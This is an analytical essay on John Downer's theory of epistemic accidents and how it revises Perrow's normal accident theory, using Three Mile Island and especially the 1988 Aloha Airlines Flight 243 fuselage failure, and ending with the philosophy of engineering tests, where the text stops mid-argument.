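# Epistemic Accidents: John Downer's Revision of Normal Accident Theory

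## Normal accident theory and the accidents it calls preventable

Normal accident theory is a sociological explanation of why some technologies suffer accidents that nobody can prevent. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, and set it out fully in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that in certain systems, small failures will eventually combine in a way that neither designers nor operators anticipated. He called the result a normal accident, or system accident. "Normal" here means inevitable, though such accidents may be very rare. The sociologist John Downer accepts the theory but thinks it covers only some of the accidents that are inevitable. Since 2010 he has argued that there are also epistemic accidents, which happen because a well-supported engineering belief turns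 out to be false.

Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents before a US government commission asked him to help investigate Three Mile Island, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. Investigators at the time usually blamed a machine or its operator. Perrow, an organizational theorist, instead looked at the connections between the parts of the plant.

### Complexity and coupling

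In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run can be perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the surrounding environment all have faults. Engineers know this, so they add redundant parts, buffers and alarms, which deal with most failures. But occasionally two or more failures, each perhaps small, interact in a way that bypasses these safeguards and confuses the people in charge. Perrow names two properties that make a system vulnerable to this.

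The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts of the system can affect one another in unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible ways. One of the book's examples, quoted at length in Collins's *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, is a fire on an airliner flying at 35,000 feet over Iowa at night. A bundle of wires had chafed, which would normally cause only a short circuit and a blown fuse, but this bundle passed behind a coffee maker. One wire shorted to the coffee maker, and the larger current burned the insulation off several others. A circuit breaker in the luggage compartment should have tripped but did not, although it worked in later tests. The crew got no warning lights. They could not dump fuel, so they landed overweight, without landing flaps, reverse thrust or anti-skid braking, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway with its brakes on fire. A galley designer would not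 expect a coffee maker to affect the landing equipment, but the shared wiring connected them.

The other property is tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast and in a fixed order, and people have little slack to isolate a failed part or keep things going another way. A dam is tightly coupled because once one part gives way, nobody can isolate it, and other parts fail too. It is not interactively complex, though, because an engineer can readily understand what is happening to it. A university is interactively complex but loosely coupled. Its departments, courses and staff affect one another in unexpected ways, yet a dean can stop trouble from spreading by finding a substitute for an absent teacher or withdrawing a mistaken decision.

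Because the two properties vary separately, Perrow plots them as the axes of a grid. These are some of the systems that he places on it:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, aircraft, chemical plants |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, trade schools | Universities, research and development firms |

System accidents mainly threaten systems in the upper right cell, where failures interact unexpectedly and then spread before anyone can work out what has happened. A system can move across the grid. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled when separation rules and narrow routes kept aircraft further apart, and the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. If a system in the upper right cell could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas of land, Perrow advises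 redesigning it thoroughly, cutting it back or giving it up.

In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) uses probability to explain why these accidents are inevitable. Any particular sequence of small mishaps that ends in catastrophe is extremely improbable, and engineers reasonably leave it out of their calculations. But a reactor has millions of interacting parts, so the number of such sequences is enormous. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant is open to a billion independent combinations of faults, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring during the plant's working life. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63 percent. Nobody could list all billion combinations in advance or design against each of them.

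### Three Mile Island

Perrow built the theory on one accident, which he analysed in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). The reactor was a pressurized water design by Babcock & Wilcox, in which hot water from the core passes through steam generators and heats a separate supply of feedwater. On 28 March 1979 the feedwater stopped, probably because a faulty check valve had let water into the condensate polisher, a unit that cleans the feedwater. Backup feedwater should have taken over, but somebody had left two valves on the backup line closed after a routine test. A tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown they were closed.

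The steam generators in this design could boil dry in two or three minutes, against fifteen or thirty in some reactors by other makers. That is tight coupling in a very literal form. As pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to let it down, as it should have, and then stuck open. Coolant drained out through it. In the control room an indicator showed the valve as closed, because the instrument registered only the signal sent to the valve and not the valve's actual position. (Downer's 2010 retelling has the valve failing to open. Perrow's version must be the right one, since a closed valve would not have drained the reactor.)

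The operators now had readings that made no sense together. Pressure in the core was low, but readings in the pressurizer, the vessel that regulates it, were high and climbing. No instrument directly measured the water level in the core. The operators feared that the pressurizer would fill completely, or "go solid", which can damage the plant. So, as they had been trained to do, they cut back the high-pressure pumps that were forcing water into the reactor, which deprived the core of water it needed. More than half of the core melted, and Perrow thinks all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

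Perrow counts four failures here and stresses that they were ordinary. One operator testified that in a plant with one or two thousand valves, you expect to find one or two out of position at times, for no good reason. The relief valve had already failed at least eleven times at other plants and once at this one. The polishers had shut the plant down twice before. Only the misleading indicator was new, and the plant had added it because the relief valve had failed there before. The staff could easily have handled any one of these problems, but they had no procedure for all four together and no way of recognizing that all four had occurred. Training covered only the accidents that designers had anticipated, since failures can combine in almost limitless ways.

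### Turner's failures of foresight

The sociologist Barry Turner studied disasters before Perrow did. Working in Britain in the 1970s, he read public inquiry reports on major accidents and found that the accidents had developed in the same way. The retrospective *Barry Turner* traces his model in detail. An organization begins with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions to match. During what Turner called an incubation period, often years long, events that contradict those beliefs pile up unnoticed or misunderstood. The rules may be out of date, or people may be busy with another problem, dismiss complaints from outsiders, or not want to think about the worst. Finally, a trigger exposes the accumulated trouble. Turner described such disasters as failures of foresight, because people could have read the warning signs but did not.

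This is a hopeful view of disaster, at least in principle, because somebody might have stopped a disaster that had warning signs. Turner was cautious about how far this was possible in practice. He wrote that our ability to reduce uncertainty and prevent disaster is limited, and he asked his readers not to judge decision-makers too harshly in hindsight. But he thought large disasters were most unlikely to come about "solely as a result of a concatenation of random events".

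Perrow, who seems not to have known Turner's work when he developed his own, believed that something close to this does happen. In a system accident, the component failures are of a kind that is routine in any working plant. Valves stick all the time and catastrophe hardly ever follows, so a stuck valve is not a useful warning. Investigators can pick out the few faults that mattered only after the accident. Downer sees this as a break with Turner and with nearly everyone who followed him. Most disaster researchers look for the errors that an organization overlooked, so that the next organization can catch them. If Perrow is right, some disasters contain no error that anyone could have distinguished from routine faults beforehand.

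Three Mile Island is an awkward example here because there were warnings, some of them remarkably specific. In September 1977 the same type of relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the high-pressure pumps. The plant was running at about nine percent of capacity, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer who investigated wrote a memo urging the company to alert other plants. The memo circulated inside the firm for months, but the company sent it out only after Three Mile Island. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had also written a report outlining the sequence that would later unfold at Three Mile Island. These warnings make the accident a very strong example of what Turner called incubation.

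Perrow set out the warnings himself, but argued that they looked like warnings only in retrospect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received some 2,000 reports of significant events every year and had no workable way to analyse them. Even an operator who had read the right memo would have had to recognize, during the emergency, that this was the type of accident it described, and operators had to decide about the pumps before anyone could know that. When Babcock & Wilcox did send out new instructions, they proved dangerous at another plant a few months later and had to be revised.

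The reply is good, but it narrows the claim. At least one engineer had foreseen the combination, so "unforeseeable" has to mean, rather than that nobody had imagined it, that nobody could have known which of the many imaginable accidents deserved attention.

### What Perrow leaves on the other side

Perrow distinguishes system accidents, which he calls normal, or inevitable, from component failure accidents, in which one failure leads to others in ways that people understand and expect. Component failure accidents are far more common, and they are the usual kind in mining, manufacturing and dams. The most notorious disasters of the 1980s also fall outside his inevitable class. Perrow reviews the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the gas release at Bhopal, the explosion at Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, finds large mistakes by designers, managers and workers in each, and calls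 all four clearly avoidable.

Perrow holds that nothing is perfect, so when he calls these accidents preventable he must mean that engineers can prepare for a failure whose consequences they can trace, not that they can make components that never fail. They can fit a backup, isolate the part, or inspect it often enough to catch the damage early. When they don't, Perrow looks for the reason in the organization and its surroundings, in things that people could in principle change. Managers are under pressure to produce, investigators with a stake in the outcome blame the operator rather than the system, and owners pass the cost of accidents on to the public.

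Downer states the position more strongly than Perrow does. He reads the theory as implying that component failure accidents should not happen if engineers are perfectly rigorous in their tests, thorough in their inspections and careful in their measurements. In his encyclopedia entry, Perrow says only that such accidents "could be prevented", then gives social explanations of why they are not. In 1981, he had added "to the extent that accidents ever can" when writing about a similar class, which he then called discrete accidents. Downer's restatement still seems fair, because Perrow's reasons for calling these accidents preventable all concern what people do with their knowledge of how a part will behave. Perrow does not separately consider cases in which that knowledge is wrong. Turner did mention erroneous assumptions, but he attributed them to rigid habits of belief, which an organization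 might also correct.

Downer says the claim that such accidents are always avoidable "is wrong". He argues that some accidents happen because engineers had good reasons to believe something false about a technology, and relied on it. Since no amount of testing, inspection or good management can guarantee that they will find such an error in time, he concludes that some accidents are unavoidable even when they begin with the failure of a single part.

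Downer intends this to add to Perrow's theory, not replace it. He accepts that many component failure accidents are avoidable because they come from carelessness or greed. But the accidents he reclassifies come from the larger of Perrow's two groups, the one that better organization was supposed to be enough to prevent.

Downer first set out the argument in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, a discussion paper published in March 2010 by the Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation at the London School of Economics. He built it around Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988. The journal version, *737-Cabriolet* (2011), develops the same case in the *American Journal of Sociology*. In a short chapter, *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019), Downer restated the thesis and suggested that it might also apply to the Fukushima nuclear accident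 and to Challenger, which Perrow had counted among the avoidable disasters. The longest treatment is his book *Rational Accidents* (MIT Press, 2024), which compares nuclear reactors and other technologies whose failure would be intolerable with the record of the modern jetliner. In the book, he renames these accidents "rational accidents".

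## How Aloha Airlines Flight 243 failed, and what was known beforehand

Downer's main example of an epistemic accident is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, the 19-year-old Boeing 737-200 was flying from Hilo to Honolulu with 89 passengers and six crew. At 24,000 feet, about 18 feet of the cabin's roof and upper walls tore away behind the front door. The escaping air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, to her death, and eight other people were seriously injured. The cockpit door was gone and the pilots could see sky overhead, but they kept control of the aircraft and landed on the island of Maui.

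The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, had to work without the most important evidence. The part of the fuselage where the failure began had fallen into the sea, and searchers did not find it. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, explains how investigators inferred the origin from the surviving structure, the aircraft's history and the condition of Aloha's other 737s. They concluded that the skin most probably gave way first along a joint called S-10L, on the upper left side. (Engineers number the stringers, the lengthwise stiffeners of the fuselage, from the top centre down each side, and name each joint after the stringer it follows.)

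### From a bad bond to a missing roof

S-10L was a lap joint, in which the edge of one skin panel overlaps the next. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a review of the accident, describes the design used on the first 291 aircraft (Flight 243's was number 152). The panels overlapped by about three inches, and Boeing joined them with adhesive and three rows of rivets. Boeing intended the adhesive, not the rivets, to carry the load from cabin pressure. When an airliner climbs, cabin pressure stretches the skin around the fuselage, and when it descends, the skin relaxes. This is called a pressurization cycle, and there is usually one per flight.

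The adhesive came on a cloth tape and cured at room temperature, so workers had to keep it at the temperature of dry ice until shortly before they used it. Downer adds that the tape collected condensation if it was too cold when workers applied it, and began to cure too early if it was too warm. Even at the right temperature, the adhesive tended to stick to the oxide on the aluminium rather than to the metal itself. The early 737s therefore had a random mixture of good bonds, weak bonds and patches with no bond.

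Where the bond was poor, moisture got between the sheets. Aloha's aircraft flew in warm, salty air, and salt water corroded the metal and forced the sheets further apart, which let in more water. As the adhesive failed, the rivets had to carry the load. Boeing had cut a recess for each rivet head so that it would lie flush with the skin, and the recess went through the full thickness of the upper sheet. This left a sharp edge around each hole where stress concentrated, and fatigue cracks grew from these edges over thousands of flights.

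Multiple site damage is the engineering term for small fatigue cracks at many neighbouring rivet holes. A single crack in otherwise sound skin has to break through intact metal to lengthen. When most of the holes in a row have cracks, only short strips of metal separate the cracks, and once one strip breaks, those beside it have to carry more load. Cracks too small to see can therefore join into a long one very quickly.

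Boeing had fitted the fuselage with tear straps, reinforcing strips meant to redirect a spreading crack before it could go far. On Flight 243, small cracks along S-10L linked up, the tear ran past the straps, and the upper fuselage ripped free. The NTSB could not say exactly why the straps did not stop the tear, but concluded that there was enough fatigue cracking in the joint, or enough of the straps had come unstuck, or both, to let it through.

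The first officer had inspected the aircraft before dawn and found nothing unusual. As she boarded, one passenger noticed a lengthwise crack through the upper row of rivets at S-10L, about halfway between the cabin door and the hood of the jet bridge, but she did not mention it to the crew. Some of the damage was therefore already visible at boarding, although Downer writes of a fatigue crack that "coalesced from nowhere". The final spread was certainly abrupt.

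Since the origin was never found, a different account of the last moments is possible. According to the "fluid hammer" hypothesis, the skin first opened in a small flap, as Boeing intended. Something then blocked the hole, possibly the flight attendant's body, and the outflowing air stopped so suddenly that the pressure surged and tore off the rest of the lost skin. Downer mentions the hypothesis in a footnote and says that it would complicate his story without undermining its main premise. He is partly right, because the design assumption that a small opening releases the pressure safely would still have failed. But the rapid joining of small cracks would explain much less of the damage, and he would need a different account of which engineering belief was false.

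### The three beliefs and the tests behind them

Aircraft engineers already knew that the skins of early 737s could crack. They thought the cracks were manageable because fatigue cracks grow slowly, so routine inspections would find them long before they became dangerous. If inspectors missed one, engineers expected the tear straps to confine it. The skin would "flap" open around a single panel, letting the air out in a controlled way and making the damage obvious without weakening the rest of the fuselage.

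There was also a limit on how large a rupture the structure had to survive, about 40 inches. Boeing's engineers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade flying through the skin, and estimated the size of hole it would make. An engineering paper, *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, describes the limit as just under two frame spacings and notes that the designers did not originally take multiple site damage into account. (Downer describes the 40 inches as two panels, but he also gives the panels as ten inches square. Two frame spacings makes better sense of the figure.)

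One of these beliefs had weakened another, though they look like separate layers of protection. In 1978 the FAA began to require manufacturers to analyse how damage would grow in new designs, and older designs received a programme of extra inspections for the same purpose. According to the FAA, the programme left out any structure whose damage would be obvious anyway. Boeing put the 737's thin fuselage skin in this category because it expected the skin to flap, so the skin was left out of the extra inspections for cracks.

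Boeing had tested for flapping. According to Downer, who cites the NTSB's accident report, engineers pressurized a section of fuselage and drove two 15-inch blades through it. The cuts crossed one tear strap and were shorter than 40 inches, and the skin flapped safely. This was a sensible test of damage from an engine blade but a poor test of what happened at S-10L, because the metal beyond the ends of the test cuts was sound. On Flight 243, the crack ran into metal that was already cracked, and some of the tear straps may have been loose.

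Boeing tested for fatigue by pressurizing and depressurizing half a fuselage section 150,000 times, which produced no major cracks. This was twice the intended life, so the design goal must have been 75,000 cycles. Flight 243's aircraft had made 89,680 flights, about 20 percent more than that goal. If cycles had been all that mattered, it should have had some 60,000 flights left before it reached the limit of Boeing's test.

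Downer argues that pressure cycles were not all that mattered, because the aircraft was old, flew in salt air and had badly bonded joints. Boeing's rig reproduced the pressure of 150,000 flights on a new, well-bonded section in a dry laboratory, but it could not reproduce nineteen years of corrosion in Hawaii. Downer reads the NTSB as suggesting that the test was unrepresentative because its theoretical basis was flawed. In its letter, the NTSB gives a more ordinary explanation, that the test section probably did not crack because its bonds were initially good. Boeing had known since the early 1970s that many bonds in service were not good, so its engineers could have learned something from testing a bad joint without any new theory of fatigue.

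Downer says that as some 737s approached their design life, Boeing acquired and tested an old airframe, and that "in each case" the aircraft performed just as calculations predicted. But the NTSB reports that multiple site cracking appeared in October 1987, during Boeing's continued fatigue testing of a 737 rear body section. If this was the retest Downer means, he describes it incorrectly. If it was another test, he omits a result that bears directly on his argument. Either way, Boeing had seen multiple site damage in a 737 fuselage six months before the accident, though it had not seen a row of such cracks break through a tear strap and take the roof off.

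### Seventeen years of warnings about the joint

Problems with the lap joint started long before 1987. The table draws on accounts by the FAA and the NTSB. A service bulletin is a manufacturer's advice to airlines, while an airworthiness directive is an FAA order that airlines must obey.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Airlines first reported corrosion in the lap joints. Boeing advised sealing them, which was only partly effective. |
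| 1972 | Boeing stopped making the cold-bonded joint and introduced a thicker one in which the rivets carried the load. It issued a bulletin on inspecting the old joints for corrosion. |
| 1974 | Reports began of tear straps coming unstuck. Boeing revised its bulletin to cover fatigue cracks, although nobody had yet found any in service. |
| 1984 | Aloha reported the first fatigue cracking in an unbonded area of a joint in service. |
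| April 1987 | A foreign airline reported several more cases. |
| August 1987 | Boeing raised its bulletin to alert status and called for inspection of all the lap joints. |
| October 1987 | Boeing found multiple site cracking in its own test. At about the same time, the FAA ordered airlines to inspect the joints along S-4, near the top of the fuselage, but not the others. |

The 1974 bulletin is hard to reconcile with the idea that the accident was unforeseeable. In it, Boeing warned airlines that fatigue cracks would develop if they kept flying with unbonded areas. Boeing based this warning on what it already knew about the joint, ten years before anyone reported such a crack. But Boeing did not tell them that the cracks might link up suddenly or that the tear straps might not stop them, so an airline could believe the bulletin and still think the worst likely outcome was a repair bill.

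By 1987, airlines had found cracks at S-4 on both sides and at S-10 and S-14 on the right. Aloha itself had found a 7.5-inch crack on another of its 737s at S-10L, the joint that failed on Flight 243. That crack was a warning, but it may also have been reassuring, because someone found it while it was still far shorter than 40 inches, as should happen if cracks grow slowly.

The FAA nevertheless limited its order to S-4. One of its employees testified that the agency had considered statistics suggesting that S-4 was the most likely to crack, as well as how much work a wider inspection would involve. The NTSB thought that a mandatory inspection of all the joints might have made the accident less likely, and listed the narrower order as a contributing cause.

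### What the NTSB blamed

Aloha inspected S-4 on the aircraft that later failed and repaired cracks on the right-hand side, but it did not do the work well. The Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* (1989) reports that James Wildey, a metallurgist, examined a piece of the repaired skin and found more fatigue cracks under the repair patches, between them and on either side. The FAA says that its order required an eddy current inspection, which uses electric currents to find cracks in metal, and that this would have detected the cracks at the time. Because of poor records, nobody knows whether Aloha's inspectors did this inspection badly or not at all.

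The FAA's order was also unclear. Boeing's bulletin said that if inspectors found cracks in a panel joint, the airline should replace all the remaining flush rivets in the joint's upper row with rivets whose heads protruded above the skin. The FAA said it had intended its order to require this too, but airlines thought they had to replace rivets only where they made the repair, and Aloha left the others in place.

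The NTSB found many other faults in Aloha's maintenance. An inspector who had found the cracks at S-4 had learned on the job from a colleague, and the only formal training either had in crack-detection methods was the same two-hour session. The inspector who first carried out the FAA's order on this aircraft could not tell investigators what signs of corrosion to look for. Aloha had divided its heaviest inspection, the D check, into 52 packages, some of which its staff did overnight, so nobody saw the condition of the whole aircraft at once. After the accident, investigators found bulging skin, missing or loose rivets and flaking paint along the joints of almost every 737 in the fleet. The NTSB thought that pilots and mechanics had come to regard these defects as normal.

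The airline also scheduled its D checks by hours rather than flights, doing one every 15,000 flight hours where Boeing recommended one every 20,000. But the accident aircraft's flights had averaged only about 24 minutes, and Aloha was making about twice as many flights per hour as Boeing had assumed. Its aircraft therefore made about one and a half times as many flights between D checks as Boeing's schedule implied. This mistake was not epistemic, since Downer himself says that engineers had long known that pressurization cycles were the main cause of fatigue in a fuselage. Aloha wrote its schedule without sufficient regard for this, and the FAA approved it.

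Two inspections late in 1987 offered another chance to prevent the accident. In November, Boeing examined Aloha's maintenance at the airline's request. It reported that the most heavily used aircraft had deteriorated and that Aloha needed a structures engineer immediately. Boeing discussed these findings only with Aloha, and the FAA inspector who oversaw the airline did not see them. The inspector also oversaw nine other operators and seven repair stations. In December, an FAA team visited Aloha, looked mainly at manuals and records, and raised no concerns about the structure of the aircraft.

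The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* found that the probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect "significant disbonding and fatigue damage". The NTSB also criticized Aloha's management, the FAA, and the lack of a permanent repair for the joint after its early production problems came to light. This official account fits well with what Turner called a failure of foresight, because the signs accumulated for years and the people who saw them either did not understand them or did not do enough.

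The board voted four to one, according to the Los Angeles Times, with Joseph Nall dissenting from the assignment of blame. He joined the other members in supporting the recommendations to the FAA. Aloha's president, A. Maurice Myers, had argued that his airline complied with FAA requirements, that substantial evidence showed the cracks were not detectable, and that closer inspections after the accident had found similar cracks in other ageing 737s. Nall likewise thought that responsibility should be spread across the aviation system, because the whole industry should have dealt with ageing airliners sooner. His view gives Downer some help against the claim that one bad airline caused the accident, but it does not help him show that nobody could have foreseen it.

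### Earlier accidents and Swift's lecture

Fuselages had failed catastrophically before. On 22 August 1981, Far Eastern Air Transport's Boeing 737-200 suffered an explosive decompression over Taiwan and broke up in the air. The FAA gives the probable cause as extensive corrosion in the lower fuselage. The accident was a warning that corrosion could destroy a 737 in flight, and that damage to the pressurized hull would not always end in a safe decompression. But the failure began in a different part of the aircraft than Flight 243's, and investigators attributed it to corrosion, not to fatigue cracks linking up. It therefore gave airlines good reason to look harder for corrosion, but less reason to doubt the tear straps in the upper skin.

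In August 1985 a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 lost its tail fin and all its hydraulic systems after the pressure bulkhead at the rear of the cabin ruptured. Four of the 524 people on board survived. Fatigue cracks had grown undetected at an incorrect repair made to the bulkhead years earlier, and the FAA says they defeated the aircraft's fail-safe design. The accident was a warning about hidden fatigue in structures Boeing had designed to fail safely, but it didn't involve 737 lap joints, and engineers could treat it as a special case because the cracks came from one bad repair. Still, the bonds in the early 737s were also bad workmanship, and there were many more of them. The accident might have prompted Boeing to ask whether its fail-safe tests on sound structures were much use for predicting how defective ones would behave.

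Tom Swift, an FAA fracture specialist, lectured on multiple site damage in 1987, the year before the accident, so at least one expert at the FAA was already concerned with it. The lecture could not have shown Aloha which of its aircraft had dangerous cracks, or how long the cracks would take to join, but it makes it harder to say that multiple site damage was unknown. Downer makes the weaker claim that neither Boeing nor the airlines considered it a particularly significant safety issue, because they did not believe that such a crack could grow from an invisible size to 40 inches between inspections.

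### How much of Downer's claim survives

Downer acknowledges that the record contains warnings, but replies that most accidents look full of warnings afterwards. He argues that engineers might have acted on the cracks if they had known what to look for and how to interpret it, but that without this knowledge the signs were "invisible even to experts who were literally staring straight at them". He also discounts the NTSB's criticism of the airline. He says that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that close examination of any technical organization will reveal practices messier than its official procedures. He considers it significant that Aloha received few, if any, sanctions.

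Downer has a point about messiness. Investigators who examine a maintenance department after a fatal accident will find faults, and they would probably have found some at an airline whose aircraft had never failed. But at Aloha, people had recognized some of the problems before the accident. A Boeing team had told the airline that its aircraft were in poor condition, and the written advice to inspect S-10L gave a reason for doing so.

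Downer says that the Aloha accident was neither preventable nor foreseeable. He has better evidence that people did not foresee how the aircraft would fail than that the accident could not have been prevented. Even the FAA, which strongly criticizes the airline, says that the joint's history of corrosion and cracking was widely known but that its implications "were not fully understood". It lists the belief in safe flapping as a flawed assumption, but notes that several tests and the fleet's record had seemed to support it.

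The accident might still have been preventable. An inspector who found the cracks at S-10L and had them repaired would have saved the aircraft, even without knowing that the cracks could link up and defeat the tear straps. Following Boeing's 1987 bulletin competently would have been enough. The NTSB said only that a wider order may have reduced the likelihood of the accident. That caution is justified, because the same staff who missed cracks at S-4 would probably have inspected S-10. But a better organization can correct poor inspections.

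I think Downer's best answer would be that the false belief helps to explain why people responded so weakly.

If a crack in the skin can only produce a harmless flap, it is reasonable for the FAA to start with the joint most likely to crack, and for Boeing to leave the skin out of its extra inspections. If they had known that a row of cracks could take the roof off, they would surely have treated S-10 as urgent. But the NTSB notes that other manufacturers did include the fuselage skin in their inspection programmes. They could have decided to do this without foreseeing that cracks would link up rapidly, as long as they were less confident than Boeing that damage would become obvious.

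Downer also presents the case as an illustration, and admits that he has simplified the engineering. When critics dispute whether a particular disaster was a normal accident, he answers that the category is an ideal type, which can be useful even if real cases fit it imperfectly. He could say the same of epistemic accidents. That defence is reasonable, because even if the Aloha accident was preventable, others of its type might not be. But it also makes Aloha weak evidence that unavoidable ones exist. The accident seems to have happened because a well-supported but false belief made known damage look tolerable, and because poor maintenance and weak oversight let the damage grow.

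### New rules for ageing aircraft

The accident changed how the FAA dealt with old airliners. The agency had previously allowed airlines to keep inspecting a suspect part and modify it only when they found a problem. The Los Angeles Times reported that in 1989 the FAA ordered $142 million of modifications to older Boeing 727s, 737s and 747s, required once an aircraft reached a certain age or number of flights. On the 737, the permanent repair was to replace the upper row of rivets in the lap joints. The FAA later required corrosion control programmes at every airline and assessments of old repairs to pressurized fuselages. In 2002 it ordered airlines to cut out and replace certain areas of the 737's lap joints.

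It also changed the rules for new designs. Manufacturers must now show, with enough evidence from full-scale fatigue tests, that widespread fatigue damage will not occur within an aircraft's design service goal. Widespread fatigue damage is the stage at which cracks have left the structure too weak to carry its required loads. Certification did not include an evaluation of multiple site damage when the 737 entered service.

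The NTSB had recommended testing every new jet airliner to at least twice its projected service life. Boeing had already tested the 737 section this way and found no major cracks. Such testing would therefore not have exposed the problem at S-10L on its own unless Boeing had happened to test a badly bonded joint. The NTSB more usefully asked that manufacturers use the tests and later analysis to identify structures prone to multiple site damage, and then design inspections to find it. It also asked the FAA to stop treating cracks in the fuselage skin as damage that would be obvious.

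The NTSB asked for continued inspections even of joints that airlines had already repaired, because it did not think new rivets would end the cracking. Investigators had also found fatigue cracks in the middle row of rivets in the S-4 joint. With the upper row repaired, 737s would fly for longer, and cracks might eventually develop in the lower row, where the outer panel would hide them from visual inspection.

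### Southwest Flight 812

Downer wrote in 2010 that engineers had revised their understanding of metal fatigue, tear straps and fuselage life since Aloha, and that "because of this there has never been an another incident like it". On 1 April 2011, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737-300 was flying from Phoenix to Sacramento at 34,000 feet when a tear about five feet long opened in its roof and the cabin rapidly lost pressure. AIN's *NTSB Sheds More Light on Southwest Scare* (2011) reports that the fracture ran along a lap joint through 58 rivet holes, and that investigators found fatigue cracks at at least 42 of them. Some of the holes were misshapen or out of line, which suggested a manufacturing flaw.

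Flight 812 had much less serious consequences than Aloha. The tear stopped, and the NTSB lists no other damage to the aircraft. If Downer means only that no other airliner had lost so much of its cabin in this way, Flight 812 is not a counterexample. But the mechanism was very similar to Aloha's. The tear, which was 50% longer than the old 40-inch limit, came from small cracks at neighbouring rivet holes that nobody had caught in time.

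The resemblance matters because Downer attributes the absence of further cases to what engineers learned. By 2011 they had known for more than twenty years that such cracks could link up, but they did not know which aircraft had badly made holes. Boeing had similarly known about poor bonding in its early joints without knowing which ones would fail. Flight 812 is therefore evidence against the broad claim that nothing similar has recurred, although lessons from Aloha may have made the second rupture less severe.

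## Why tests cannot fully establish that a design is safe

Downer's claim that some component failures are unavoidable depends on a theory of knowledge in which engineers can do their work properly and still believe something false about a machine. To support this, he draws on philosophers and sociologists of science who argue that no test can completely settle a claim about the world, because every test depends on assumptions that someone would have to check another way.

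### The picture Downer rejects

On a common view of engineering, the facts about a machine can be established by measurement. A competent engineer who follows the right procedure will find out whether a panel can hold a certain load. If the panel then fails in service, this view implies that somebody measured badly, skipped a step or ignored a result. The British sociologist Harry Collins called this the "canonical rational-philosophical model" of expert knowledge, in which formal rules lead from measurements to facts and the expert's own judgement adds nothing.

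If the model were right, every accident that began with a false belief would result from somebody's mistake, and a better organization could have prevented it. In the abstract of *737-Cabriolet*, Downer criticizes "a realist epistemology" in which every failure implies an error that somebody could in principle have foreseen.

Collins also suggested that the model appeals to so many people because "distance lends enchantment". Outsiders see a technical result but not the many judgements that its producers know went into it. Downer uses metal fatigue as his example. Engineers' models predict cracking fairly well in laboratory tests that apply known loads to simple shapes of nearly flawless metal. But a real airframe is full of rivet holes and small imperfections, and its loads vary. Engineers admit that even their most elaborate calculations for a real airframe are essentially informed guesses.

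Downer slightly oversimplifies the history of the model he rejects. He places Karl Popper at the end of a line of philosophers, beginning with Francis Bacon, who tried to perfect a method that would lead to the truth. But Popper held that tests can refute a theory but never prove it, however many it passes. That is already much of Downer's own point, so he may not need the more radical thinkers he prefers.

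### Which factors to include

Downer argues that a test is no more reliable than the engineer's judgement about which factors matter. An engineer comparing two alloys keeps temperature, moisture and purity the same for both, so that nothing else can explain a difference in strength. An engineer testing whether an aircraft is safe instead tries to reproduce everything about real flight except the danger, which is why test flights carry no passengers.

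A test can control only finitely many factors, but an endless number might matter. Philosophers sometimes call this the problem of relevance. Downer (2009) points out in *Epistemological Chicken* that an engine on a wing differs slightly from one on a test stand, and a white engine differs slightly from a blue one. The colour almost certainly makes no difference, but engineers believe this because of what they know about how engines work, without having tested every engine in every colour. They need a theory to choose which factors to control in a test.

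The theory rests on earlier tests, and engineers also used theory to choose the factors in those tests. Boeing focused on pressurization cycles in its 737 fatigue test because of such a theory.

Downer calls this a "fundamental circularity", which makes it sound worse than it usually is. An engineer who doubts one test can often run another that relies on different assumptions. Suppose each of two tests has a one-in-ten chance of missing a certain flaw. If the tests are independent, the chance that both miss it is one in a hundred. But if both miss it for the same reason, such as a shared false assumption, the chance is still one in ten. Downer is most persuasive about this second situation, because a test will not reveal a mistake in the design if the same mistake shaped the test.

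Downer opens his 2019 chapter with the example of *Klebsiella planticola*, a soil bacterium that helps plants decompose. In the 1990s, a German company modified it to turn farm waste into alcohol and leave a sludge that farmers could use as fertilizer. When researchers in Oregon added the sludge, which still contained live bacteria, to soil in which wheat was growing, the wheat died within two weeks. One of the researchers, Elaine Ingham, later told a New Zealand commission that the US Environmental Protection Agency had missed the danger because its initial tests used sterile soil, which contains no other organisms for the bacterium to affect.

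Ingham withdrew her claim that the agency had formally approved field trials, and conceded that her fears of worldwide crop damage went beyond what she had observed. Downer still thinks the fears were reasonable. But even if he is right, the omitted factor was fairly obvious. Anyone planning to release a soil bacterium might ask what it does to living soil, and the Oregon group tested this with pots of wheat. The case shows how a standard test can leave out something important, but it is much weaker evidence that a diligent tester could not have included it.

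### The philosophers and sociologists Downer relies on

The French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine gave their names to a general form of the difficulty, which philosophers call underdetermination. Nobody can test a hypothesis alone. To predict what a test will show, an engineer needs the hypothesis H together with a set of assumptions A₁ to Aₙ about the equipment, the materials and the surroundings:

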